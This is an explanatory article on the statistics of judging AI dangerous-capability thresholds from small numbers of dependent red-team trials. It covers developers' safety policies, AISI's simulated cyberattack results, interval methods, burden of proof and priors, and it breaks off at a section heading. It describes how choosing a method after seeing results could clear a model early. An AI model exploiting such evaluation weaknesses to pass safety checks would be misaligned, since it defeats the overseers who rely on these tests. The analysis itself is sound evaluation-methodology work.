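# Estimating AI capability thresholds from few, dependent red-team trials

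## What a capability threshold is and what a red-team trial measures

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer or government has said it will change its safeguards or decisions. Typical examples are the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon and the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human direction. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators run red-team trials. They give the model, alone or working with a person, a task that stands in for the dangerous one, and score each attempt as a success or failure. Evaluators often run only ten or twenty of the more expensive kinds of trial, and these trials are seldom independent of one another. How much the results can establish about the model depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

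### How developers word their thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers that have published such policies. The wording differs between companies, but the thresholds are mostly written in prose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give people with a basic technical background enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat. The corresponding level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) applies to a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has a threshold for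 systems that can "significantly help" people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential.

None of these definitions contains a number, so somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". The developers largely acknowledge this. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. At OpenAI, an internal committee weighs the test results together with all other available evidence.

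The thresholds for automated AI research do include numbers. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5, or if it observes or expects a doubled rate of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automation. But these numbers describe a company's costs and rate of progress, which a count of successes and failures does not directly measure. Even with these numbers, people can disagree about whether a threshold has been met. Zinner (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, compared with the policy's factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations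 leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

For thresholds that trials can inform, the evaluator has to choose a limit, which is a number that represents the worded threshold. OpenAI's automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", performance levels fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. Google uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert opinion as well as test results.

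Published limits are rare. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, recorded one in a risk management framework that appears to be xAI's. Under that limit, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This tests whether safeguards make the model refuse, and doesn't measure what the model could do if it complied. xAI again referred to quantitative thresholds in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). In its 2026 framework of the same title, xAI bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the evaluations were.

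The choice of limit can matter more than any of the statistics that follow. Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate of 20% is far above a limit of 5% and far below a limit of 50%. Choosing which limit better represents "meaningful assistance" requires a judgement about how a real attack would go, and no estimator can replace that judgement.

Who carries the burden of proof also matters. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a model had Critical cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has them. In statistical terms, the claim is about the upper end of the range of plausible success rates, which can be high after few trials even when the model has rarely succeeded. The wording may soon change. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation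 in May but was rewriting it by August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Three quantities an evaluator may want

The simplest quantity is the success rate, the probability that a single trial succeeds under stated conditions. Suppose an evaluator sets a limit of 5% and sees 2 successes in 20 trials. The estimated rate is 10%, and the evaluator wants to know whether the true rate could still be below 5%. In a review of capability metrics, METR treats a model's score as a function of what the evaluator spends on the attempt, so a success rate is incomplete unless the stated conditions include a budget.

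The half-success point is the difficulty at which a model succeeds in half of its trials. If a model completes nearly all tasks that take a skilled person fifteen minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none that take two days, its half-success point is two hours. METR's "50% time horizon" is a half-success point that expresses difficulty as the time humans typically need. The method only works if some tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. METR quotes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that had a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Without the cap, success rates would have been too high to calculate a time horizon.

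Success within N attempts, written pass@N or ASR@N (for attack success rate), is the chance that at least one of N trials succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a success rate of p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 64% for p = 2% and N = 50. If a model instead always succeeds at one of fifty tasks and never at the other forty-nine, its average success rate is also 2%, but after fifty attempts at every task it has still solved only 2% of them.

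Real systems fall between these extremes. METR cites figures for AlphaCode, an AI system that writes programs. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% on a first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran repeated attempts on 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts spread over many more values. That spread matters because an attacker gains nothing by retrying a prompt on a model with no randomness, which gives the same answer every time, but a prompt that works one time in ten will probably work eventually.

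Which quantity to use depends on the threat. If the attacker loses little by failing and can recognise a success, the relevant quantity is the chance of success within N attempts. If a single failure would expose the attacker or use up scarce material, the success rate of one trial is more relevant. The half-success point depends less on the particular attack and is more useful for tracking how capability changes from one model to the next.

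### Why the trials are few

The trials that most resemble the real threat tend to be scarce. OpenAI separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", such as red-teaming by human experts and laboratory studies of biological work. Evaluators can repeat the automated tests almost without limit, but these tests measure proxies, and OpenAI uses deep dives to check what the proxies seem to show. It describes deep dives by outside evaluators as resource-intensive.

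Expert time, task length and scoring limit the number of red-team trials. Trials need experts to take part or to design the tasks, and the tasks can be long. METR mentions AI research tasks on which developers compare models with what a person achieved after 8 or 40 hours. If a trial paired a person with a model for 40 hours, twenty trials would take 800 hours of skilled work. Scoring can also take a lot of work, because someone has to check whether a long task succeeded, and METR notes that progress within an attempt is hard to measure unless checking takes very little work.

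The shortage of trials is worse when a threshold is worded in terms of "counterfactual" help. To estimate what the model adds, the evaluator needs a comparison group that works without it, and each participant in that group is one fewer for the trials with the model.

### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues stress the difference between the observed share of successes, which is the estimate, and the underlying probability that an evaluator wants to make a claim about. That probability is defined over some population of tasks and conditions.

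When an evaluator runs ten independent trials on a model with a true success rate of 20%, the obvious estimator (successes divided by trials) gives exactly 20% in only about 30% of such experiments. In 11% of them, every trial fails and the estimate is zero.

Bias is the average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment, minus the true value. The plain success share has zero bias. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016, which gives a typical error of about 13 percentage points. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

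A biased estimator can have the smaller mean squared error. Suppose the evaluator adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing, which pulls every estimate towards 50%:

| True success rate | Estimator (ten trials) | Average estimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Plain share | 20% | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| 20% | One success and one failure added | 25% | 0.0111 | 0.0136 |
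| 5% | Plain share | 5% | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 5% | One success and one failure added | 12.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |

The adjusted estimator has a smaller error than the plain share when the true rate is 20%, but nearly twice the error when the true rate is 5%. The better choice therefore depends on the true rate, which the evaluator does not know. This is a reason to distrust any general claim that one estimator is better than another on small samples.

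A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that should capture the true value in a stated proportion of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Coverage is the proportion the method actually achieves. In the example with a true rate of 20%, the standard textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, has coverage of about 89%. Most of the shortfall comes from experiments in which all ten trials fail, because the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero.

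All of these measures concern sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't reduce other kinds of error. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the success criterion that evaluators care about from the judge (a person or a program) that applies it, often imperfectly. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes, a model that never succeeds will appear to have a success rate of 5%, whether the evaluator runs twenty trials or twenty thousand. Weak prompting or poor tools lower the measured success rate, so OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound.

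### Independent and identically distributed trials

The formulas above rest on an assumption that statisticians call "independent and identically distributed". Independent means that the outcome of one trial does not change the probabilities for any other. Identically distributed means that every trial has the same success rate. Tosses of one coin satisfy both conditions. Red-team trials break them in several ways:

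- Evaluators make repeated attempts at one task. Ten attempts at an easy task all tend to succeed, and they reveal little about the other tasks in the population.
- One person makes many attempts. When a human works with the model, that person's skill affects every one of their results.
- Testers learn. The twentieth attempt benefits from the nineteen before it, so the success rate drifts in the course of the study.
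- Evaluators build many tasks from one template. If the variants share a weak point, the model may pass or fail nearly all of them together.
- The search follows earlier successes. Testers, or programs that search for attacks automatically, drop what failed and vary what worked, so later trials come from a different distribution than earlier ones.
- Testers stop at the first success. Each attempt may be independent of the others, but the results now determine how many attempts there are.

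Trials that share tasks, people or templates mainly give the evaluator less information than the same number of independent trials would. The estimate itself can also shift when red-teamers learn from earlier trials, search for approaches that work, or decide when to stop based on the results.

A single exercise can easily combine most of these. Suppose two testers each work on three variants of the same task, make up to four attempts at each variant, and move on as soon as one attempt succeeds. The log could contain up to 24 trials, but they come from two people and one template, and a disproportionate share of them will come from the variants that were hardest for the model.

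## Judging one success rate against a fixed limit

The simplest case has one unknown success rate, p, and n independent trials that all share it. The evaluator fixes n in advance, counts X successes and compares the result with a limit such as 5%. (Stopping early, for example at the first success, changes the calculations.)

The maximum likelihood estimate of p is the value that makes the observed results most probable. A particular sequence with X successes in n trials has probability p^X × (1 − p)^(n − X). The slope of its logarithm is X/p − (n − X)/(1 − p), which equals zero at p = X/n. The method of moments sets the expected result of one trial, p, equal to the sample average, X/n. Both methods therefore estimate p as successes divided by trials, so three successes in ten trials give 30% and no successes give 0%.

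So with a single success rate, the result depends on the interval around the estimate and the decision rule, but not on which of the two estimators the evaluator uses.

### Four kinds of interval

The textbook interval uses a normal approximation. It is s ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the success share X/n and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. With no successes, the interval has zero width.

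The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share. It contains every p for which the observed share lies within z standard errors of p. Solving for p gives the endpoints (X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(X(n − X)/n + z²/4). With no successes, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²).

For X successes in n trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the success rate at which X or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which X or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the upper end as 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when there are no successes.

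The beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before the trials. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after X successes in n trials the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters a + X and b + n − X. The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) puts more weight near 0% and 100%. With no successes, the middle 95% starts slightly above zero, so *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) sets the lower end of the Jeffreys interval to zero in that case.

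| 95% interval | 3 of 10 | 0 of 20 | Coverage with ten trials and a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 0% to 0% | 40% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 0% to 16.1% | 91% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 0% to 16.8% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 91% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 9.3% to 60.6% | 0% to 11.7% | 99% |

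For 3 successes in 10, the methods mostly agree, and every interval is at least about 50 percentage points wide. The methods differ much more when successes are rare, as they usually are near a low limit.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the coverage of these methods by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of independent trials at each of the sample sizes 3, 10, 30 and 100. They then computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, including bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results 10,000 times.

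The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals captured the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 trials, the 95% normal-approximation interval had coverage of only 92.5%. A direct calculation with the same uniform spread of rates gives about 77% for ten trials and 50% for three. The figure for three trials is so low because all three have the same result half the time, and the interval then has no width. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to their stated confidence at all four sample sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than it needed to be. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. (When they grouped the trials, only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept the right coverage.)

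The experiment somewhat favours the uniform prior, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution. A Bayesian interval with the correct prior has the correct average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, including one centred at about 17%. The Bayesian intervals for these were too wide in small samples, but they improved fairly quickly with more data.

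These figures are averages over many possible rates, which is a bigger concern for red-teaming because an evaluator has one model, whose true rate may be close to the limit. The last column of the table gives the coverage at a true rate of 5%. Wilson's coverage falls to 91% there and can be worse at even lower rates. If the true rate is 1.7%, at least one of ten trials succeeds in 16% of experiments, and a single success puts the whole Wilson interval above the true rate. Brown and colleagues found the same dip close to zero in larger samples and proposed correcting the lower end of the interval.

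Adding trials doesn't reliably make the normal approximation more accurate. For a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues calculated that its 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95.1% of the time with 17 trials and 90.4% of the time with 18. Coverage rises and falls as trials are added because the number of successes must be a whole number.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. Thulin estimates that it adds roughly 1/n to the interval's width, which is about ten percentage points with ten trials. But *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) describes it as the correct choice when being conservative is essential. A claim that a model is safe seems like such a case. The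 Clopper-Pearson interval has at least its stated coverage at every true rate, whereas the Wilson interval is close to its stated coverage only on average. Wilson is still a good way to describe a result when no decision depends on it.

### Three of ten and six of ten

In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 runs. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

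The observed success rate doubled from the first checkpoint to the second, but the Wilson intervals (11% to 60% for the first and 31% to 83% for the second) overlap between 31% and 60%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the checkpoint made no difference, the 9 successes in 20 runs would be spread at random over the two groups of ten, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). The result is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

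The p-value is also weak evidence that the two checkpoints are equally good. With a uniform prior for each, the probability that the newer one has the higher success rate is about 90%. The gap between this figure and the p-value is larger than it needs to be, partly because the p-value counts uneven splits in both directions. A one-sided test, which counts only splits in favour of the newer checkpoint, gives 0.18. The rest of the gap arises because Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite a result that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors that treat one model as perfect and the other as hopeless.

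To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, so this would take a lot of compute.

Other evidence can help when runs are this expensive. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The number of steps completed helps too, because the pass-or-fail count discards most of what distinguishes the first checkpoint from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. On the 32-step attack, the first checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 in 0 of 10, and Fisher's test on those counts gives p = 0.21.

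*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That default may be sensible when test questions are easy to add, but in dangerous-capability trials it would discard useful information, because an exact interval for ten runs is valid, though wide.

### When every trial fails

Suppose all 20 trials fail. The estimate is 0%, but a model with a success rate of p would fail 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^20. This probability drops to 5% at p = 13.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 14%. (The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval in the table is higher, at 16.8%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.)

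When none of n trials succeeds, a common shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. The rule works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 5%. For 20 trials it gives 15%, which is slightly too high.

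An evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, n independent trials would all fail with probability 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. If one trial succeeds, the evaluator needs 93 trials in total. For a limit of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 straight failures.

Even a fairly safe model can fail to meet this standard. If a model's true success rate is 1%, a fifth of the limit, the chance of seeing no successes in 59 trials is only 55%.

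The number of failures also depends on the method:

| Method for the one-sided 95% bound | Straight failures needed to rule out 5% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 58 | 5.1% |
| Wilson | 52 | 6.9% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 38 | 14.2% |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that supposedly noninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no successes. Here, the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors changes the required number of trials by 20, even though both seem to assume similarly little. An evaluator who can pick the method after seeing the results could use this difference to clear a model early.

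### The burden of proof

An evaluator can use the same data to test the claim that the success rate is below the limit and the claim that it is above, though often the data will support neither. The evaluator accepts the first claim if the results would be very unlikely for a model at or above the limit, so the burden of proof is on whoever says the model is safe. Testing the second claim puts the burden on whoever says the model is dangerous.

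With exact binomial tests at the 5% level and a limit of 5%, the results divide as follows:

| Trials | Successes that show "below 5%" | Successes that show neither | Successes that show "above 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none possible | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| 20 | none possible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 59 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 93 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 or more |

With 10 or 20 trials, no result can show that the model is below the limit. If the policy requires safeguards unless someone proves the model safe, it will require them whatever the results of a 20-trial test.

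In the earlier example of 2 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could still be below the limit of 5%, since a model with a rate of exactly 5% would succeed at least twice in 26% of such experiments. The rate could also be as high as 28%, the one-sided upper bound.

AISI's first result, 3 of 10, is just enough to show a success rate above 5% on that simulated attack. It doesn't show a rate above 10%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would succeed at least three times in ten runs 7% of the time. It doesn't show a rate below 50% either. For any limit between about 9% and 61%, the ten runs can't establish whether the rate is above or below it.

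Comparing a success rate with a limit is a one-sided test, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that Wilson's coverage looks better for two-sided intervals than for one-sided ones. With 20 trials and a limit of 5%, an evaluator using a one-sided Wilson bound would take 3 successes as proof that the model is above the limit. A model with a rate of exactly 5% produces 3 or more successes 7.5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 1.5 times what the evaluator intended.

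### Unequal costs and prior evidence

The usual 5% error rate is a convention. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be catastrophic, an evaluator might demand 99% confidence that the success rate is below the limit. For a 5% limit, that takes 90 failed attempts in a row. If a wrong clearance would be easy to detect and reverse, 80% confidence might be enough, which takes 32 failed attempts in a row.

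In decision theory terms, let M be the loss from clearing a model whose rate is above the limit, and F the loss from restricting a model whose rate is below it. Restricting has the lower expected loss if the probability that the rate is above the limit exceeds F/(F + M). If the two losses are equal, the cutoff is 50%. If M is 19 times F, the cutoff is 5%.

This rule uses the probability that the success rate is above the limit, and calculating that probability requires a prior. With ten trials, the prior has a large effect. The following table gives the probability that the rate is above 5% under three priors. The first is uniform. The second is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5%. The third is the prior of an evaluator who started with a uniform prior, saw the previous model fail 59 times in a row, and treats those failures as if they came from the new model.

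| Result | Uniform prior | Prior with an average of 5% | Prior from 59 earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 57% | 13% |
| 2 of 10 | 98% | 82% | 31% |

If a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false restriction, an evaluator with either of the first two priors should restrict the model even when all ten trials fail. The evaluator who relies on the previous model should clear the new one after ten failures but restrict it after a single success. If the two errors are equally bad, that evaluator should clear the new model even after two successes in ten.

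The third prior assumes that the new model is no more capable than the old one, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. In AISI's tests, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete the second simulated attack, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A prior based on the first checkpoint's failures would have counted against a capability the newer one had. Earlier trials are still evidence, and new ones are expensive, but if the evaluator uses earlier results at all, they should probably count for much less than the same number of new trials.

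Evaluators can use prior knowledge more carefully. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) adjusts the Clopper-Pearson interval to a prior belief about p. If the evaluator correctly believes that p is near 0% or 100%, the adjusted interval has better coverage than the Wilson interval and is narrower, but if the belief is wrong, its coverage may be bad. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Xiao, Su and colleagues used six reference models' results on each question to work out where a new model ranks among them. With 20 questions, they could place each test model in one of seven ranges with a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, even this detailed knowledge of other models left the most likely range with a probability below 50%.

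It's better to state the costs openly and use the whole posterior distribution than to avoid priors and put the 95% upper bound into the cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound this way can backfire, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. Suppose an attack has two independent stages, and the model fails all 20 trials of each. Multiplying the two upper bounds of 13.9% gives a 1.9% chance of completing the attack, while uniform priors give an expected chance of only 0.2%. This extra caution is hard to keep track of, and it could make one threat look worse than another only because evaluators split it into fewer stages.

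### What "cannot rule out" means

In the simple case of one success rate and a fixed limit, "could not rule out" means that the upper bound on the rate is above the limit. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities was based on more than test results, so it does not correspond to a single binomial test.

At the start of testing, a developer cannot rule out that a model's success rate exceeds the limit, even if the model can't do the task at all. With a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, this stays true for at least the first 58 trials. Saying "we cannot rule it out" therefore tells readers little unless the developer also gives the limit, the confidence level and the number of trials. If the developer still cannot rule it out after 300 trials, the model must have succeeded several times, but after 10 trials it may not have succeeded at all.

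The developer's next step depends on the burden of proof. If it applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability, having few trials counts against release, which gives it a reason to run more. Having few trials favours release if the developer instead waits for proof that the model is above the limit. With 20 trials, it would fail to get that proof about 65% of the time for a model whose true success rate is 15%, three times the limit.

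More trials can't resolve every kind of doubt. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. Another hundred runs would greatly narrow the interval for the success rate on those networks, but we would learn very little about the success rate on a defended one.

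## Maximum likelihood and the method of moments with several parameters

A single success rate describes a model well only if all the tasks are about equally hard for it. If the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, the evaluator needs a second parameter for how much the tasks differ. Maximum likelihood and the method of moments give the same estimate of a single rate, but with the second parameter they can give different estimates from the same results.

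### How the two methods work

Karl Pearson introduced the method of moments in 1894. Moments are averages such as the mean of the outcomes and the mean of their squares. With two parameters, the evaluator writes the model's mean and variance in terms of the parameters, sets them equal to the sample mean and variance, and solves the two equations. A third parameter requires a third moment, such as the average cubed deviation from the mean.

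Maximum likelihood, whose theory Ronald Fisher set out in 1922, works as it does for a single rate, except that the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the observed data) now has a slope for each parameter. At the maximum, all the slopes must be zero at once. There is often no formula for this point, so a computer has to approach it in steps.

Chen and Xiao (2022) note in *Novel Closed-form Point Estimators for the Beta Distribution* that the two methods agree for the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions but differ a lot for most others. For those three, the sample moments contain all the information in the data about the parameters. In most other families, the sample mean and variance omit some of that information, which maximum likelihood uses.

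Maximum likelihood does best in large samples. The logarithm of the likelihood then looks like an upside-down parabola near its peak, and a sharper peak means that the data determine the parameters more precisely. The distribution of the estimate approaches a normal distribution centred on the true value, and its variance approaches the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. The method of moments usually has a larger variance, however much data there is.

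### Why the guarantee says little about small samples

The guarantee describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. In most models the bias of maximum likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/n and its standard error in proportion to 1/√n. The bias is therefore negligible next to the standard error in large samples, but it can be large when n is small, especially if the model has many parameters.

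*Focused median bias reduction* (Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias of maximum likelihood estimates of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the square of a point's distance from the centre of a distribution, in units of the distribution's spread. Ten variables require estimating 65 means, variances and covariances. From 128 observations, maximum likelihood overestimated a true value of 1.68 by 0.26 on average, and the bias roughly halved each time the sample doubled. With 30 variables and 495 unknowns, it overestimated a true value of 3.86 by 1.60, and only 2% of a million simulated samples gave too low an estimate. A correction the paper proposes almost removed the bias in the ten-variable case, but with 30 variables and 128 observations it made the estimates 0.41 too low on average.

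The parabola argument also assumes that the peak lies inside the range of possible values. With few trials, the likelihood may keep rising all the way to the edge of that range, for example to a success rate of 0%. The usual standard error, which comes from the curvature at the peak, then means nothing. (Penalised likelihood, which adds a term that pulls estimates away from the edge, is one remedy.)

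The likelihood can also be so flat that the position of its peak is nearly arbitrary. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example in which a language model judges the same items several times. When the correlation between repeated judgments is close to 1, each new judgment is nearly a copy of the last, so the data contain little information about how often the judge is wrong. In the simulation, two error rates added up to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.9, the maximum likelihood estimates of this sum were about 0.2 too low on average. In three of the four settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about a third of the time.

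### When the parameters multiply with the data

Maximum likelihood usually relies on the number of parameters staying fixed to approach the true value. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 what can happen when the number grows. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of many objects twice to estimate the variance of the weighing errors, σ². Each object has its own unknown weight, so it adds two measurements and one parameter.

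Maximum likelihood estimates an object's weight as the average of its two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Each measurement is |x₁ − x₂|/2 from that average, so the mean squared deviation is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Since x₁ − x₂ has variance 2σ², the expected mean squared deviation is σ²/2. As *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) explains, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is therefore inconsistent, because it converges to half the true variance as the number of objects grows.

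The error is smaller with more measurements per object. *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) reports that maximum likelihood with J measurements gives (J − 1)/J of the true variance, so five measurements give 80%. The paper's main result is that minimum message length, a rival method whose supporters had used this problem to demonstrate its strengths, does no better.

Something similar happens with successes and failures. Suppose an evaluator has people try each task once with the model's help and once without. The evaluator gives every task its own difficulty parameter and uses maximum likelihood to estimate r, the factor by which help multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Tasks with two successes or two failures don't affect the estimate of r, because an extreme difficulty fits them perfectly. For a task with one success, the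 maximum likelihood difficulty makes the two fitted success probabilities add up to 1, so the fitted odds are √r with help and 1/√r without it.

Among tasks with exactly one success, the odds that the success came with help are r. Maximum likelihood fits these odds as the square root of its estimate of r, so in the long run the estimate approaches r². If help raises the success rate from 25% to 50%, the odds triple, but the estimate approaches nine. An evaluator who started from the 25% rate would conclude that help raises it to 75%.

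*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues that maximum likelihood is unfairly blamed for the fault of an ill-defined model. It adds that we should be sceptical of any method that seems to give consistent estimates in such a model. Whether the model or maximum likelihood is at fault, the practical advice for evaluators is to avoid giving each task a free parameter when it has only a few attempts. They can instead treat the tasks' success rates as draws from one distribution with a fixed number of parameters.

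### The beta-binomial model

In the beta-binomial model, each task has its own success rate P, which comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Given that rate, the n attempts at the task are independent. The mean success rate over all tasks is p = α/(α + β).

To find the variance, score each attempt as 1 or 0 and take two attempts at the same task. They both succeed with probability E[P²], the average of P². Their covariance is therefore E[P²] − p², which is the variance of P. For a beta distribution this equals p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). A single attempt has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation between the two attempts is

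ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

This is the intraclass correlation. The number of successes k on one task is a sum of n scores, so its variance contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(k) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0, all tasks are equally hard and the variance is that of the ordinary binomial distribution. If ρ is 1, the model always succeeds at some tasks and never at the others, and the variance is n times as large.

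For the method of moments, let m be the overall share of successes and S² the variance of the success counts across tasks. Putting them into the formula and solving for ρ gives

ρ = [S²/(nm(1 − m)) − 1]/(n − 1).

Then α + β = 1/ρ − 1, and α is m times that sum.

For maximum likelihood, the evaluator needs the probability of k successes on a task. This is the number of possible orders, n!/(k!(n − k)!), multiplied by

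[α(α + 1)…(α + k − 1)] × [β(β + 1)…(β + n − k − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 1)].

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all tasks. Its logarithm is a sum, so a factor such as α + 1 adds 1/(α + 1) to the slope in α. Setting the slopes in α and β to zero gives two equations, which a computer can solve.

With two attempts per task, the mean and variance determine the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes. The two methods then give the same estimates, as long as the moment estimate is a possible parameter value and the divisor in S² is the number of tasks. With three or more attempts, the mean and variance don't capture everything about the distribution of the counts, and the estimates usually differ.

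### Six tasks with five attempts each

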